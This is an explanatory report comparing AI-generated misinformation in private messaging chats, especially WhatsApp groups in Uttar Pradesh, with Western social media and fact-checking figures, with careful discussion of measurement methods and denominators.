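# AI-Generated Misinformation in Messaging Apps and Low-Literacy Settings, Compared with Western Social Media

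## What is being compared, and why might the setting matter?

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the sender's intent; disinformation is the deliberate kind. Generative models, AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video, have made both easy to produce in many languages. Most research on countering online falsehoods comes from North America and Europe, and much of it concerns public feeds such as Facebook's and X's. In parts of countries such as India, Pakistan, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa, many people get their news through private chats, and many read little or are new to the internet. AI-generated falsehoods may spread and persuade differently there, though there are reasonable arguments both for a larger effect and for hardly any difference.

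In November 2026, a post on X carried a video that seemed to show Prince Harry hitting his wife, Meghan, in front of their children. Staff at the fact-checking site Lead Stories put the video through an online detection tool, which classed it as "made or edited with OpenAI", and found no established news outlet reporting such an incident (*Fact Check*, 2026). They could check it because the post was public. Strangers could also dispute it in the replies, and X could label it or show it to fewer people. Suppose a woman in Nairobi saves the same video and forwards it to fourteen relatives on WhatsApp. It arrives under her name, and nobody at the company can see it. A relative who doubts it has to say so in front of the family, and fact-checkers won't learn that it is circulating there unless one of the fourteen passes it on to them.

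The Harry video is a deepfake, meaning AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Many AI-made falsehoods involve no real person. Full Fact's *Video of England flags hanging from flats* (2026) examined one such clip, in which the residents of a block of flats hang out England flags after someone tells a neighbour to remove his. The British fact-checkers spotted wrongly drawn St George's crosses and glitches in the sound, which a viewer with a small phone could easily miss. A synthetic face does not prove that the content is false, since some Indian news channels have experimented with AI anchors and AI clones of their popular presenters, according to Reuters Institute's *India*. Cheapfakes are an older form of deception that needs no AI. Someone cuts real footage misleadingly or puts a new caption on an old photograph.

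Text is the hardest kind of AI-generated misinformation to study. A language model can write a rumour, translate it and rephrase it a dozen times, and the finished message may carry no trace of its origin. Researchers who look inside private chats have measured very little false text. They have mostly measured images, audio and video, so most of what they know about AI-generated falsehoods in chats concerns those formats.

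### Private chats and public feeds

WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta and has more than two billion users, encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender and the recipients can read them. Meta therefore cannot inspect a forwarded video to judge whether it is true. WhatsApp labels messages that have passed through a long chain of forwards as "forwarded many times", but the label does not indicate whether the content is accurate. On a feed-based platform, the company can read what users post and can attach a warning or remove the post.

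Software on Facebook, X or TikTok selects what each user sees and tends to favour whatever holds attention, whereas WhatsApp displays messages in order of arrival. A falsehood in a chat spreads when someone decides to pass it on. Udupa and Wasserman (2025), in *WhatsApp in the World*, add that content in one group cannot easily reach another, and that users have no public profile where follower counts and likes show their standing.

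On messaging apps, the sender is usually someone the recipient knows, which can make disagreeing socially awkward. Udupa and Wasserman report, from the studies in their collection, that people in South Africa and Kenya regard correcting a relative or a fellow church member as impolite, or as disrespectful to elders. But Badrinathan and Chauchard, in *Researching and Countering Misinformation in the Global South*, cite qualitative accounts of family members correcting falsehoods as well as spreading them.

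Messaging apps and social media feeds partly overlap. WhatsApp now has channels and bulk forwards, and political organisers run broadcast groups in which the sender may be a stranger. Researchers have also documented messages moving between WhatsApp, Facebook and X in Nigeria and India. Feeds, for their part, have become less supervised than the usual contrast implies. Ncube, Wasserman and Seward note in *Information Disorder and Resilience in the Global South* that by 2025 many platforms were rolling back fact-checking partnerships and other safeguards, and that moderation had always been poor in African languages. A Facebook user who reads only a minority language may see few more warnings than a WhatsApp user does.

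### Which countries, and which people

"Western" is shorthand for North America and Europe. The other side of the comparison is harder to name. Badrinathan and Chauchard use "Global South" for Latin America, Asia, Africa and Oceania, though they acknowledge that not every country in those regions is poor. Taken literally, the term would include Japan and Australia, so it is safer to name specific countries where the evidence allows.

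A bigger difficulty is that country and platform tend to change together. A study that compares Indian WhatsApp groups with American Facebook feeds varies both, so it cannot show which one produced the difference. Separating the two would also require studying Western chats and Indian feeds, both of which are common. For Western chats, Udupa and Wasserman point to people in parts of the former East Germany who are reluctant to discuss politics in public and do so in encrypted channels, and to far-right groups in Europe and North America that moved to messaging apps after Facebook and Twitter expelled their leading figures.

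Usage figures confirm the overlap. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford, surveys online news users in 48 markets every year. In its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 43% of respondents across these markets use Facebook for news, 34% YouTube, 26% Instagram and 20% TikTok. In India, about 58% rely on YouTube for news and 44% on television, and the institute places WhatsApp close behind YouTube among social platforms there. For Brazil, Ncube and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of 80% getting news digitally, largely through WhatsApp and YouTube. Dependence varies much more than access. Some 48% of Indonesian respondents call social media and video networks their main source of news, compared with 18% of German respondents.

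These numbers, the best-known on news habits in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, describe the people least likely to have trouble reading a message. The samples represent younger English-speakers, according to Reuters Institute's *Analysis by country and market* (2026), and in Kenya and Nigeria the survey covered people only up to age 50. Respondents could choose Hindi in India or Swahili in Kenya, but most chose English.

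That gap matters because writers on the subject often treat three kinds of disadvantage as one. Low literacy is limited ability to read and write. Low digital literacy is limited skill in using and judging online services, and a retired teacher who reads two newspapers a day may well have it. The third, living in a poorer country, concerns a person's surroundings, which can include a government that struggles to get reliable information to its citizens, news outlets controlled by politicians or their friends, and platforms that invest little in the local language. A software engineer in Lagos lives with all of that but may have neither of the first two disadvantages. A farm worker who cannot read may use voice notes and YouTube with ease. He can hear a cloned voice directly, but false text reaches him only if someone reads it aloud.

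Ronzani (2025), in *Towards the study of world misinformation*, identifies two further conditions, poverty and being offline. Poverty uses up the attention needed to check a claim. Being offline reduces exposure to online falsehoods but also removes the means of checking those that arrive by word of mouth. The various disadvantages need not all have the same effect on belief. In Indonesia, one analysis of eight national surveys, cited by Badrinathan and Chauchard, found that younger, better-educated and wealthier people were more likely to believe falsehoods.

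### From production to action

For a false message to do harm, someone has to produce it and someone has to distribute it, by posting or forwarding. A person then has to encounter it, believe it, and act on it, for example by voting differently, refusing a vaccine, or joining a mob. Forwarding is also an action, and it distributes the message further. People sometimes forward messages without believing them, to amuse others or to ask whether they are true.

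AI's most obvious effect is to lower the cost of producing misinformation. The setting can matter at every later stage. In a chat group, people may see the same story from several relatives, and Ronzani points to the theory of complex contagion, which holds that people may need to meet a claim several times, from several peers, before they accept it. Badrinathan and Chauchard argue that belief turns into violence more readily where the state cannot or will not step in. They cite lynchings in India linked to WhatsApp messages, but also ethnic violence in Ethiopia that followed falsehoods on Facebook, which suggests that the danger of violence depends at least as much on the state as on the app.

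An invented example shows why a measurement at one point in the chain cannot settle the comparison. In place A, 1% of users see a certain falsehood, and 40% of those who see it believe it. In place B, 5% see it and 10% of them believe it. The share of users misled is the product of the two:

- A: 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004, or 4 people in every 1,000
- B: 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 5 people in every 1,000

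People in A are four times as easy to fool, but more people in B have been fooled. A researcher who measured only gullibility would rank A as worse off, and one who measured only exposure would rank B as five times worse off, though B has only a quarter more misled people. Counting only the people who act on the false belief can reverse the order again. If half of the misled people in A act on it and a fifth of those in B do, then 2 people in 1,000 act in A and 1 in 1,000 in B.

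Prevalence, the share of a stated body of content that is of a given kind, is a less direct measure still, because it counts messages rather than people. Suppose one message in a thousand is false and each user receives a thousand messages a month. If the false messages are spread evenly, each user receives about one a month. If they are all in a few political groups, most users receive none. Prevalence is the same in both cases, so it cannot rank two settings on its own, and neither can gullibility.

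### Three rival expectations

The most common expectation is that the setting makes people more vulnerable. Ronzani thinks the people whom research leaves out are probably more exposed to misinformation and less equipped to resist it, though he offers this as a reasonable presumption, not a finding. Badrinathan and Chauchard argue that where official information is scarce and the press is captured, people rely on informal networks and must work harder to tell good sources from bad ones than they would in a country with independent media. If they are right, the same AI-made clip should mislead a larger share of its viewers in such places. Western audiences may not have a press they trust, however. Only 25% of Americans surveyed by the Reuters Institute said they trust the news most of the time, while overall trust was 39% in its Indian sample, which was not representative.

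Sceptics have a strong argument that AI won't much change the number of people misled, whether in Karachi or Chicago. An old photograph with a false caption already costs nothing to make, and people have limited time and appetite for rumours, so AI-made clips would replace cheapfakes rather than add to them. The argument is weaker about the kind of misinformation people see, because human forgers could seldom produce a convincing recording of a local candidate in a language with few speakers. Badrinathan and Chauchard acknowledge that some researchers consider the whole misinformation problem overstated, but warn against applying that judgement to countries where a rumour can lead to a killing.

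Another possibility is that existing habits and human providers decide the outcome. A human provider is a person or organisation that makes or distributes misinformation, such as a party media cell, a paid influencer or a group administrator. Ncube and colleagues hold that trust, perceptions and the standing of local media remain crucial even as generative AI arrives. Udupa and Wasserman describe women in Brazilian favelas who received messages in their church's WhatsApp group calling Jair Bolsonaro, the right-wing presidential candidate, a "man of God", and who switched their support to him from progressive parties. The congregation and its convictions already existed, so a generative model would probably not have added much. If cases like this are typical, two groups in the same town should differ more than two countries do, and AI should matter most where an organised provider adopts it.

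These expectations can each be right about a different part of the chain. Sorting them out depends on the distinction between mediators and moderators. A mediator is a step through which a cause works, while a moderator makes the effect of a cause larger or smaller. If a clip persuades more people in a family chat than in a feed because it comes from an aunt they trust, then trust in the sender is a mediator. On the vulnerability view, low digital literacy is a moderator because it makes the clip more persuasive to people who receive it. Party loyalty would also be a moderator if a party's supporters believed a smear against a rival party that the rival's supporters dismissed.

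To test whether trust explains the chat's effect, an experimenter could send the same clip to similar people, some from a relative and others from an unknown number, and check whether it is still more convincing in a chat than in a feed when the sender is a stranger. To test whether digital skill changes the size of the effect, the experimenter could show the clip to some skilled and some unskilled users, withhold it from others in both groups, and compare how far it shifted belief in each group. This comparison needs people who never saw the clip because some of them will believe the story anyway.

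## How much of what circulates in private chats is made by AI?

Generative models produced about 1% of the images in thousands of WhatsApp groups in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, in the months around the 2024 general election. Most of those images were greetings, gods and decoration. The estimate excludes video, audio and text, and it is more than two years old. Its reliability depends on how the researchers got access to the chats and which AI-generated images they could recognise.

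### Ways into an encrypted chat

Meta cannot give researchers a sample of WhatsApp messages, because it cannot read them. Someone inside the conversation has to let the researchers in.

Indian political parties advertise WhatsApp groups that anyone can join through a link. *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021) studied fear speech in such groups. To find them, researchers searched Google, Facebook and Twitter for WhatsApp's standard invitation address together with the name of a politician or party. They joined the groups they found and saved what members posted, including 2.7 million text messages. Garimella and Eckles collected posts in much the same way before India's 2019 election for *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (2020). Journalists helped them label a sample of the images, and about 13% were known misinformation, made up of old photographs out of context,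 doctored pictures and memes, none of which required generative AI to make.

According to surveys, about one in six Indian WhatsApp users belongs to a public group of this kind, so the method covers many people. But these users have chosen to hear about politics. The method also misses family chats, which researchers cannot join by searching for a link.

Researchers can see more of what circulates in private chats through tiplines, which are numbers to which users forward suspicious messages for fact-checking. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) compared submissions to one Indian tipline during the 2019 election with the contents of public WhatsApp groups. The researchers sorted the tipline's images into about 23,000 clusters of near-identical pictures, and only 25% of the clusters matched anything in the public groups. Some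 of the rest presumably came from family groups or one-to-one chats, though some may have come from public groups the researchers had not joined.

The tipline received 67% of the images that members had shared at least 100 times in the public groups, but only 23% of equally popular text messages. Anyone who relies on tiplines will therefore see a smaller share of the false text than of the false images.

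Tipline data cannot show what share of all messages is false or AI-made, because people send fact-checkers the messages they doubt. They are unlikely to submit harmless messages, such as good-morning cards, or convincing fakes that raise no suspicion.

Data donation, in which users consent to share anonymised content from their own chats, comes closest to capturing ordinary conversation. *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) describes how it works in India and Brazil. A fieldworker visits, explains the project and asks the person to scan a code with their phone, as they would to connect WhatsApp to a laptop. A list of the person's groups then appears on the fieldworker's tablet. The software preselects every group with at least four members and 15 messages in the past fortnight, and the donor can deselect any of them.

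The software then copies up to two months of past messages and, if the donor agrees, two months of future ones. It removes names and phone numbers and blurs faces. The researchers keep an image unblurred only if it appears in at least five groups and contains nothing personal. Donors typically receive phone credit.

Donors cannot share one-to-one chats, even if they would like to, so the data exclude anything sent only in those chats. In a pilot in one district of Uttar Pradesh, donors had an average of about 140 one-to-one conversations and only 3.3 groups that qualified. The groups they donated were large, with a median of 104 members.

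Donors also differ from their neighbours. When Garimella and Chauchard approached randomly chosen people in the district in August 2023, no more than 15% donated, despite fairly generous payment. Some refused, but more than half had no smartphone, had no mobile data at that moment, or used WhatsApp too little to qualify. The researchers switched to quotas, with many local fieldworkers each recruiting a few donors from specified demographic groups. The resulting sample was varied but still excluded people without a working smartphone, who probably include many of those who read little or are new to the internet.

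Donors may also withhold their worst groups. The Indian participants in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) shared only the groups they were comfortable sharing, and groups full of hatred or party scheming are likely ones to withhold. The pilot is fairly reassuring, since its 379 donors shared 1,094 groups, an average of 2.9 each out of the 3.3 that qualified.

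### The 2023 pilot

Researchers first used donated chats to look for AI-made material in 2023, when about 400 people from villages in central and northern India donated chats from more than 1,000 groups between August and October. *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, an early draft on the results, reports that Garimella examined by hand about 2,000 items that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times" and recognised fewer than a dozen as AI-made. Tech Policy Press gives slightly different figures for the study: 500 users and 1,858 viral messages, of which 1%, or about 19, contained AI-generated content. On either count, the share was about 1% or lower.

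Several of these items were deceptive. People had shared synthetic pictures of a grand new railway station in Ayodhya as if they were photographs, and had presented an AI image of Prime Minister Narendra Modi as a natural phenomenon in Fiji. In one video, a muscular Hindu monk with AI-animated lips made hateful remarks about Muslims. The items also included soft pornography and some inspirational clips.

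Garimella reasoned that anything spreading widely would reach at least one of the donors, which is a fair argument for viral content. But only about 1% of WhatsApp messages in the donated groups carry the "forwarded many times" label. The pilot therefore doesn't show how much of the other 99% was made by AI, including anything a campaign might tailor to a small audience. He found no AI-written text, and thought that either the models still wrote poor Hindi or he could not tell their writing from a person's.

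### The 2024 count

*The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections* (Chauchard and Garimella, 2026, *The International Journal of Press/Politics*) covers more than viral messages. The figures below come from a summary of the article on the researcher Fabio Giglietto's website. In nine districts of Uttar Pradesh, 3,547 people donated data from about 6,500 groups. These groups contained 5.5 million messages from March to July 2024, including 2.1 million images.

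Two million images were too many to inspect by eye, so the researchers drew a random 10%, about 210,000, and ran them through Gemma 3 27B, an open-weights model from Google, which flagged those that looked AI-made. OpenAI's GPT-4o then checked the flagged images, and human experts reviewed the 3,158 still suspected of being AI-made. The experts confirmed 0.7% of the sample as AI-made.

Human review was essential because AI images were so rare. If 110 of every 10,000 images are AI-made and a filter wrongly flags just 1% of the genuine ones, it will raise about 99 false alarms, nearly as many as there are AI images. In the study, 0.7% of 210,000 is roughly 1,500 images, so the experts seem to have rejected about half of what the two models passed to them.

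Reviewers can remove the filter's false alarms, but they never see the AI images it discards. To estimate how many it had missed, Chauchard and Garimella measured its recall, the share of AI images it detects, on images whose origin was known. The filter detected 98% of those made with Stable Diffusion XL, an older image generator, but only 49% of those made with FLUX.1, whose output is more photorealistic.

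If the reviewers' verdicts are right, the true share is roughly the confirmed share divided by the recall:

- at a recall of 0.98: 0.7% ÷ 0.98 = 0.71%
- at a recall of 0.49: 0.7% ÷ 0.49 = 1.43%

The real figure depends on which generators people in Uttar Pradesh were using, and nobody knows the mix. The researchers therefore also audited a sample of the WhatsApp images that the filter had discarded. This is a more realistic test because pictures on WhatsApp are often compressed, cropped or covered in writing. Their corrected estimate is about 1.1% (95% interval 0.9% to 1.8%), which implies a recall of around 0.64. Such a wide interval is hard to avoid, because at 1.1% only about one discarded image in 250 would be AI-made.

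The 0.49 figure probably understates the filter's performance on this collection, because FLUX.1 was released in August 2024, after the last of the donated messages. It is a better guide to how the filter would perform on newer images.

The 1.1% figure may also be too low. The recall check covered only Gemma's first pass, and GPT-4o or the experts may have wrongly rejected some AI-made images later. If they rejected a fifth of them, the true share would be about 1.4%. Blurring faces may have hidden more cases, because a badly joined face is one sign of a deepfake. The auditors also had to judge which discarded images were AI-made, so any image realistic enough to fool them would be missing from both the estimate and its interval. Chauchard and Garimella treat 1.1% as a lower bound, which seems right.

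Still, the estimate would have to be far too low to fit the predictions that AI would flood the election. AI images could have made up 10% of the total only if the researchers missed 93 of every 100 AI images.

### Mostly greetings and gods

Two-thirds of the AI images (67%) were phatic, meaning that people send them to keep in touch and the content hardly matters. About a third of the AI images were generic greetings or motivational quotes, and another 23% were art or entertainment. Religious and patriotic pictures were common. Only 3.7% of the AI images were explicitly political, and about 1% contained hate speech. Misinformation was rare and consisted mostly of pseudoscientific health claims and flattering pictures of infrastructure, like the railway station in the pilot.

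If 1.1% of images are AI-made and 3.7% of those are political, then about 4 in every 10,000 images in the groups are political AI images (0.011 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0004). Across all 2.1 million donated images, that is about 850, or one for every seven or eight groups over the whole period. Not all of these were false, since a political image can be an obvious fantasy, such as a portrait of a candidate as a lion.

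The multiplication assumes that the AI images the filter missed were about as political as those it caught. That may be wrong, because a fake news photograph is meant to look real and may be harder to detect than a glowing blue god. Confirmed political AI images come to about 2.6 per 10,000 (3.7% of 0.7%). If the corrected estimate is right, the filter missed another 40 AI images per 10,000. If a quarter of those were political, they would add 10, bringing the total to nearly 13 per 10,000. That is three times the result of the multiplication, but still only about one image in 800.

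For comparison, Garimella and Eckles identified 13% of images in public political groups in 2019 as misinformation. Explicitly political groups made up only about a tenth of the groups donated in Uttar Pradesh. If misinformation had been as common in those groups as in the 2019 sample, and absent from all the others, it would have made up about 130 of every 10,000 images. This comparison is only rough because the years and the groups differ, but it fits the sceptics' view that fakes made without AI already met most of the demand.

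Chauchard and Garimella give several explanations for the low numbers: AI tools took some effort to use, cheapfakes cost less and persuaded better, and many people distrusted the glossy look of synthetic pictures. These are plausible, but a count of images cannot show which of them, if any, mattered. Each could also weaken as the tools become easier to use and their output less glossy.

Religious, Hindu nationalist and pro-BJP groups (the BJP is India's ruling party) contained about twice as many AI images as expected from their share of the collection. Members of these groups would have seen a higher proportion of AI images than the overall 1.1%, while someone who used WhatsApp only for a work group and a cricket team may have seen almost none.

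### Did people forward AI images less?

AI images were less likely than other images to reach the "forwarded many times" label. Chauchard and Garimella take this as a sign that a synthetic look discourages people from forwarding an image. Another explanation is that people rarely forward greetings far, whether or not they were made with AI.

The evidence for this comes from Nemani and Garimella (2026), who studied messages apparently from the same donation drive in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*. Their dataset also has 5.5 million messages, but they report 3,127 participants, 4,818 groups and a period of April to September 2024, so the two teams probably selected the data differently. They used AI models to sort the messages by topic, then counted how many in each topic had gone viral, as shown by the "forwarded many times" label. Among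 images, 0.67% of greetings had the label, compared with 1.43% of political images and 5.67% of violent ones.

AI images were mostly greetings and other pleasantries, so they would have gone viral less often even if nobody had noticed or minded that they were synthetic. Separating the effect of an image's subject from the effect of its synthetic look would require comparing AI-made greetings with ordinary greetings, and AI-made political images with ordinary political ones. The political comparison is the one that matters for misinformation, but it would be difficult even in a collection this large because so few of the AI images were political. The pilot's handful of viral AI items included several deceptive ones, which suggests that a synthetic look does not always stop people from forwarding a picture.

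### How far the estimate reaches

A figure for chats in Uttar Pradesh would be useful in itself because the state has more than 220 million people. There is no strong reason to expect the same figure in Karachi or Nairobi, where the languages, parties and habits of WhatsApp users differ. The mix of messages also differs between India and Brazil. In Garimella and Chauchard's pilots, images made up close to 40% of messages in India, and Brazilians sent considerably more audio and video than Indians did. A count of images would therefore cover a smaller share of chats in Brazil than in India.

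The restriction to images matters in India too, because video spreads much further. Nemani and Garimella found that 10.32% of political videos had gone viral, about seven times the rate for political images. For health, 8.87% of videos and 1.19% of images had gone viral. If AI-made videos were as rare as AI-made images but were forwarded like other videos, each would reach many more people than each image, and the 2024 count would include none of them.

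Studies that count only images also miss synthetic audio. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which ran a tipline during the 2024 election, received more videos with synthetic audio tracks than deepfakes of other kinds, according to an account published by the World Economic Forum (2024). A real video of a politician with a cloned voice laid over it would pass any inspection of still images, since every frame is genuine. The tipline also received many cheapfakes, so its experience is consistent with AI being a small part of the problem, but it does suggest that researchers who counted only images missed the most deceptive AI material.

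Text is the largest gap in the evidence. It made up about half of all messages in the Indian and Brazilian pilots, but there is no estimate of how much of it language models wrote.

The estimate's biggest weakness is probably its age. The donated messages predate the video generators of 2025 and 2026, and AI content has grown quickly wherever researchers have tracked it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates, after correcting for missed cases and false alarms, that almost a quarter of web pages had some AI-written text by August 2026, compared with hardly any before 2022. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) reports that a fact-checking organisation's count of AI-made fake content rose by 308% between those years. Neither figure concerns private chats. But if AI images in Uttar Pradesh's groups had multiplied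 at the Brazilian rate, their share of all images would have risen from 1.1% to about 4.5% in a year.

It is not clear that detection has kept up. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of the popular chatbots tested by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, between February and August 2026 could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Chauchard and Garimella's first two filters were also general-purpose models. Anyone who repeated their study today with the same tools might get the same raw result even if the true share had risen. If the filter's recall had fallen to 0.2, for example, a true share of 3.5% would again show up as 0.7%. Only a new recall check, with images from current generators, would reveal the increase.

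No later estimate of the AI share in private chats has turned up for any country, and the closest sources don't provide enough data to calculate one. *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa’s 2024 Elections* (2025) draws on 22,384 messages from 47 politically active groups but gives no overall AI share. In Brazil's 2026 campaign, one monitoring project analysed 413 political AI items from social networks, according to Balduino's *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório* (2026). Another found 554 deepfakes among 920 items that used AI, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026). Both projects started from AI content, so their counts don't show what share of all posts used AI.

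## How does that compare with Western social media?

About one in six of the misleading images that users flagged on X up to January 2026 were AI-generated, as were about one in eight of the misleading videos. In the European Union and Norway, 15% of the articles that fact-checkers published in September 2026 concerned AI-made or AI-altered content. The 1.1% estimate from WhatsApp groups in Uttar Pradesh is far lower, but much of the gap arises because it is a share of all images, including greetings, while the Western figures are shares of content that somebody had already picked out as suspect. Closer comparisons narrow the gap and may reverse it.

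### What users flag on X

The largest studies are about X, partly because the company lets anyone download the data from Community Notes, its crowdsourced fact-checking system. Users write short notes correcting posts they consider misleading, and other users rate the notes. X displays a note only if people with differing viewpoints find it helpful.

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 posts that had received at least one helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025. They used Gemma 3, the model that served as the first filter in Uttar Pradesh, to identify notes that referred to AI-generated content. Of the posts, 6,024 (7.3%) had at least one such note. The model was given only the notes, not the pictures, so the figure depends on what the note writers noticed and chose to mention.

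The published percentages imply an AI share of about 9% for posts with images, 9% for those with video and 3% for those with neither. The 3% is the closest available estimate for AI-written text on X, but it is a poor one. Some of those posts linked to a deepfake hosted elsewhere, and a note writer who suspects that a language model wrote a rumour has no visual error, such as a sixth finger, to cite as evidence.

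Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, followed the notes for another year, to January 2026, and kept only those about images or video. They included notes that got too few helpful ratings to appear on X. To sort about 150,000 pairs of notes and posts, they searched the notes for phrases such as "AI-generated" and used Gemma 3 to examine each post with its note. AI accounted for 16.3% of the image pairs and 12.8% of the video pairs. Manual checks of a sample agreed with the AI label for 91% of the images and 87% of the videos.

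These results suggest growth since the earlier study, although the two teams selected posts differently. The later percentages are averages over a period that began in 2021, when few people could make a convincing synthetic picture, so the share at the end of 2025 was presumably higher. Cheapfakes still dominated, with genuine pictures or footage in a misleading context making up 60% of the image pairs and 76% of the video pairs.

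Both studies miss any AI-made falsehood that fooled everyone or that nobody bothered to flag. X is also an imperfect stand-in for the West. Only half of the posts in Drolsbach and colleagues' collection were in English, with Japanese the second most common language, and some of the English posts presumably came from non-Western cities such as Lagos or Delhi.

AI-made falsehoods seem to get more engagement on X than other falsehoods. Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-made falsehoods received 16% more reposts and 19% more likes, after adjusting for topic, format, account size and other differences. Among the most popular 1% of flagged posts each month, Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI images were over-represented by an average factor of 1.56 and AI videos by 1.25. Part of this advantage may come from how posts enter the data. AI-made videos received their first note after a median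 of 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for videos presented in a misleading context, so perhaps only the more popular AI-made videos receive a note.

In Uttar Pradesh, AI images were less likely than others to go viral, but most were greetings and other pleasantries. The studies of X, by contrast, compared misinformation only with other misinformation. An AI-made smear could spread more widely than an old photograph on WhatsApp too, and this would hardly change the Indian count.

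Feeds also carry plenty of AI content that nobody flags as false. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit of TikTok and Instagram, described AI imagery that included plausible fake scenes, mockery of authority figures, invented history and generic stock pictures. Some accounts used AI agents to automate research, production and posting. Like the AI-generated gods and greetings in Uttar Pradesh, much of this material doesn't necessarily mislead anyone. An audit of a random sample of everything ordinary users see could produce a Western counterpart to the 1.1% figure.

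### Five percentages from one month

An invented example shows how much the choice of denominator can change the result. Suppose people in one country share 100,000 images in a month. Generative models made 1,000 of them, 900 harmless and 100 misleading. Another 1,900 misleading images are cheapfakes. Of all the images shared, 1,000 go viral, including 8 made by AI. Fact-checkers have time to check only 100 of the misleading images, and they choose 20 AI fakes and 80 cheapfakes. A university project logs 15 AI fakes.

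| What the researcher counts | AI-made | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Viral images | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Misleading images | 100 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Fact-checked images | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Incidents in the log | 15 | 15 | 100% |

All five percentages are correct. The log's percentage is 100% by design, so only the count of 15 is informative, and that count would rise with more research assistants at the university.

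The jump from 5% of misleading images to 20% of fact-checks comes entirely from the fact-checkers' choices. They examined one in five of the AI fakes (20 of 100) but only about one in 24 of the cheapfakes (80 of 1,900), which gave an AI fake 4.75 times the chance of a check. In terms of odds, meaning AI items divided by other items:

- odds among misleading images: 100 ÷ 1,900 ≈ 0.053
- odds among fact-checks: 0.053 × 4.75 ≈ 0.25, or 20 AI fakes to 80 cheapfakes

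Fact-checkers may prefer to check AI fakes because they are new, attract readers and sometimes contain visible errors that prove they are fake. If a team checked 20 AI fakes one month and 40 the next, out of the same total number of checks, it could report that AI's share had doubled even if what people shared had not changed.

A similar calculation gives a rough figure for Uttar Pradesh to compare with X's. For every 10,000 images, the donated groups contained roughly 4 to 13 political AI images and, if the 2019 rate of misinformation still applied, about 130 misleading images made without AI. If every political AI image is counted as false, AI made up between 3% (4 ÷ 134) and 9% (13 ÷ 143) of the misinformation. On X, the share for posts with images was about 9% up to January 2025.

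This conversion uses a five-year-old rate of misinformation and leaves out AI-made health claims, so it can't show that Indian chats contained less AI-made misinformation than X did. But it means that 1% in one study and 9% in another could describe much the same situation.

### Fact-checkers in India and Europe

Fact-checking data allow a closer comparison between the regions, since several organisations report what share of their work concerns AI. The Indian site BOOM published 1,067 fact-checks in 2025, of which 219 (20.5%) dealt with AI-generated items, up from 8.35% in 2024 (Chowdhury, 2026, *BOOM Annual Report 2025*).

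Another Indian figure from 2024 is much lower, at about 2%. It comes from Project Shakti, in which Indian fact-checkers pooled their work during that year's general election. The subject matter probably explains some of the difference. BOOM's *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Misinformation Peaked In 2024* (2025) lists investment and health scams, along with claims about the election, among the main topics of that year's AI fakes. An election project would have had less reason to check the scams.

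The European figures come from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), whose network includes fact-checkers throughout the EU and Norway. Its coordinator, Tommaso Canetta, said in an interview with the EESC, the EU's economic and social committee, that EDMO sends member organisations a monthly questionnaire about the disinformation they have detected. Between 30 and 40 usually reply.

EDMO (2025) reported an AI share of 12% for October 2025 (210 of 1,722 articles), a record at the time. EDMO's *AI-Generated Disinformation Is on the Rise* (2026) reported a new record of 16% for December (252 of 1,605). The share was 15% in September 2026 (235 of 1,525), after a drop in August, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026).

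A single trend can shift the European figure. The share rose by four percentage points between May and June 2026, and EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to the popularity of AI-generated clips of supporters in football stadiums, many of them sexualised. EDMO also counts articles rather than distinct falsehoods, so a clip that fact-checkers in ten countries examine can count ten times.

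India's share was higher for 2025. Europe's 12% in October was a record, so its average for the year was probably about 12% or less, compared with BOOM's 20.5%. Fairly small differences in how fact-checkers chose which claims to check could produce this sizeable gap. The odds that a fact-check involved AI were 0.26 in BOOM's total (219 ÷ 848) and 0.14 in Europe's October total (210 ÷ 1,512), a ratio of about 1.9. If BOOM's preference for checking AI fakes over other falsehoods was 1.9 times as strong as the Europeans', AI could have made up the same share of misinformation in both places.

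One organisation's count may also misrepresent a country of 1.4 billion people. Alt News, another Indian fact-checker, examined 39 AI-generated videos or images in 2025, fewer than a fifth of BOOM's number. European organisations presumably differ as much, but the monthly average doesn't show this.

The EDMO count for the EU and Norway excludes Britain, but Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked by October 2026. Its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* had already described a "step change in volume" the year before. The British share is slightly higher than BOOM's figure for India, but this doesn't show that the UK has a bigger problem, because the figures cover different periods and AI video improved in the meantime.

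AI-generated misinformation may account for a larger share of fact-checks than of harm. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* assessed 112 AI-made or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026. It judged 94 of them substantively false or misleading, but found a substantive potential for specific harms, such as unrest or financial loss, in only 46 of the 112 (41%). The items were a selection of examples, so that percentage does not apply to AI fakes in general, but it does suggest that a fact-checker's total can include a lot of content with little or no effect.

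A high Indian share also isn't strong evidence about private chats. Full Fact's staff search for claims in the news media, social media and the record of Parliament, which are all public. Indian fact-checkers also have tiplines, but these give only a partial view of private chats. BOOM's 20.5% is therefore better evidence of what Indian fact-checkers encounter and choose to check than of what a villager in Uttar Pradesh receives.

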